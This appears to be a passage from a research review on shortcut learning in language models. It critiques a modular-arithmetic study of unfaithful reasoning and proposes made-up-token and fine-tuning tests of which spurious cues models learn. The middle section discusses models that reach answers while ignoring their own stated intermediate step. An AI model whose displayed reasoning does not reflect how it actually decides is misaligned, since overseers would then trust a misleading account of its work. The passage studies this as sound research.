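2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

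The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and the answer, −1, becomes 96. The researchers corrupted a number in the problem with probability ε₁ and the first number of the intermediate step with probability ε₂, but kept the correct answer to the original problem. A model could calculate the answer from the intermediate step, which is easier, or directly from the problem.

With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, the model first learned to use the step and reached about 90% accuracy. Later in training, it switched to using the problem and reached about 99%. When ε₂ was below a critical level, models kept using the step. They also kept using noisier steps when the problem was harder to calculate directly. As in Marty and colleagues' compression account, models learned a simple rule first and replaced it only when a more complex one was accurate enough to be worth learning.

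The researchers tested for faithfulness by randomly changing the first number of the intermediate step and checking whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't used the step.

They then introduced a shortcut with problems of the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, modulo 38, where c values of 0, 2 and 19 were supposed to make 0 a likely answer. On problems with these values, changing the intermediate step had less effect on the model's answer, and the model more often reached the right answer after a wrong step. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcut features make reasoning less faithful.

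The arithmetic produces part of this result without any unfaithfulness. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, so even a model that follows the step perfectly won't change its answer. When c is 19, a random change to the step leaves the right answer the same half of the time, and when c is 2, once in 19 times. Across the three values, a perfectly faithful model would keep its answer in

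(1 + 1/2 + 1/19)/3 ≈ 52%

of cases, compared with about 8% across all values of c. Similarly, a wrong step often leads a faithful model to the right answer. A value of 2 is barely a shortcut at all, since it gives the answer 0 only once in 19 times. A fairer test would use only changes to the step that ought to change the answer.

The noise experiments don't have this problem, and they plausibly explain how a model could come to ignore its own reasoning. But they use tiny models with a single intermediate step, and the researchers leave tests on large language models for future work.

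### Which properties have had a controlled test

The table separates experiments in which researchers controlled the correlation from those in which they only observed a finished model's behaviour. It includes the Llama models that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned.

| Property | Correlation controlled | Behaviour observed |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | GPT-2 and OPT (Tang and colleagues), GPT-3 (Si and colleagues), Llama 2 and 3 (Zhou and colleagues) | GPT-4 and others (Yuan and colleagues) |
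| Style | GPT-2 and OPT, Llama 2 and 3 | GPT-4 and others |
| Topic or genre | GPT-3 | – |
| Overlap | GPT-3 | GPT-4 and others |
| Length | GPT-3 | – |
| Position in the text | GPT-2 and OPT | GPT-4 and others |
| Grammatical template | OLMo-2 (Shaib and colleagues) | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Dependence on a second token | – | – |
| Order of two tokens | – | – |

Only the two properties that Bastings and colleagues proposed have not been tested directly in large language models. Templates involve order, but they also involve vocabulary and grammar, so they don't isolate the effect of order. Newer models sometimes change their answers when premises or answer options are reordered, but nobody has traced this to a correlation in their training data.

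Studies that did control these properties controlled them only partly. Two features that are equally predictive in a prompt can have been very unequally predictive in pre-training, as text-davinci-002's preference for entailment suggests. Ease of learning has been tested only indirectly, for example by repeating a trigger word. Si and colleagues point out that extractability is hard to apply to in-context learning because it is usually measured by training a classifier.

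### A test without access to the training data

Made-up tokens would get round much of this problem, because a model has probably never seen them with any label. A prompt could contain 40 short reviews, each with two made-up tokens at random positions. In 36 of them the tokens would point to the correct sentiment, and in four they would point to the wrong one, so every shortcut would have a predictivity of .9. There would be three versions:

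| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single-token | #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1; the second token is irrelevant |
| Token-in-context | #0 and #1 keep these meanings next to #d, but swap them if the second token is #c |
| Ordered-pair | Both #0 and #1 are present, and the first decides the label |

If #c and #d are equally common with each indicator and each label, no single token predicts the label in the token-in-context version, which removes the weakness in Bastings and colleagues' design. "Next to" would be misleading if the tokens were far apart, so the distance between them should vary in the same way in all three versions. The labels should be neutral letters, and swapping them between prompts would cancel out any bias the model has towards one letter.

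In the test reviews, the tokens would always point to the wrong sentiment, so accuracy would show whether the model followed the tokens or the review's actual sentiment. Running the test with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning protects against all three shortcuts equally.

Ease of learning also has a natural measure here. Give the model prompts in which only the tokens predict the label, and add up

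Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | earlier examples, xᵢ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label yᵢ of each new text xᵢ. This is minimum description length with the prompt in place of training. Some companies don't reveal these probabilities, but researchers could estimate them by asking the same question many times.

The single-token shortcut would probably have the lowest total. As in the proposed experiment with the chef and the waiter, researchers could draw its tokens from larger groups until the totals matched. If the ordered pair still caused more errors, order would have its own effect. If the difference disappeared, ease of learning would be enough to explain it.

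A prompt can't reproduce the shortcuts that a model learns over months of training. To study these, researchers could extend the surname experiment by continuing to train an open model on invented biographies. The surname would predict the birth city in one version, only the combination of first name and surname would predict it in another, and the order of two given names would predict it in a third. If ρ and ease of learning were equal across the versions, any difference in false answers about people not in the biographies would come from the form of the cue.
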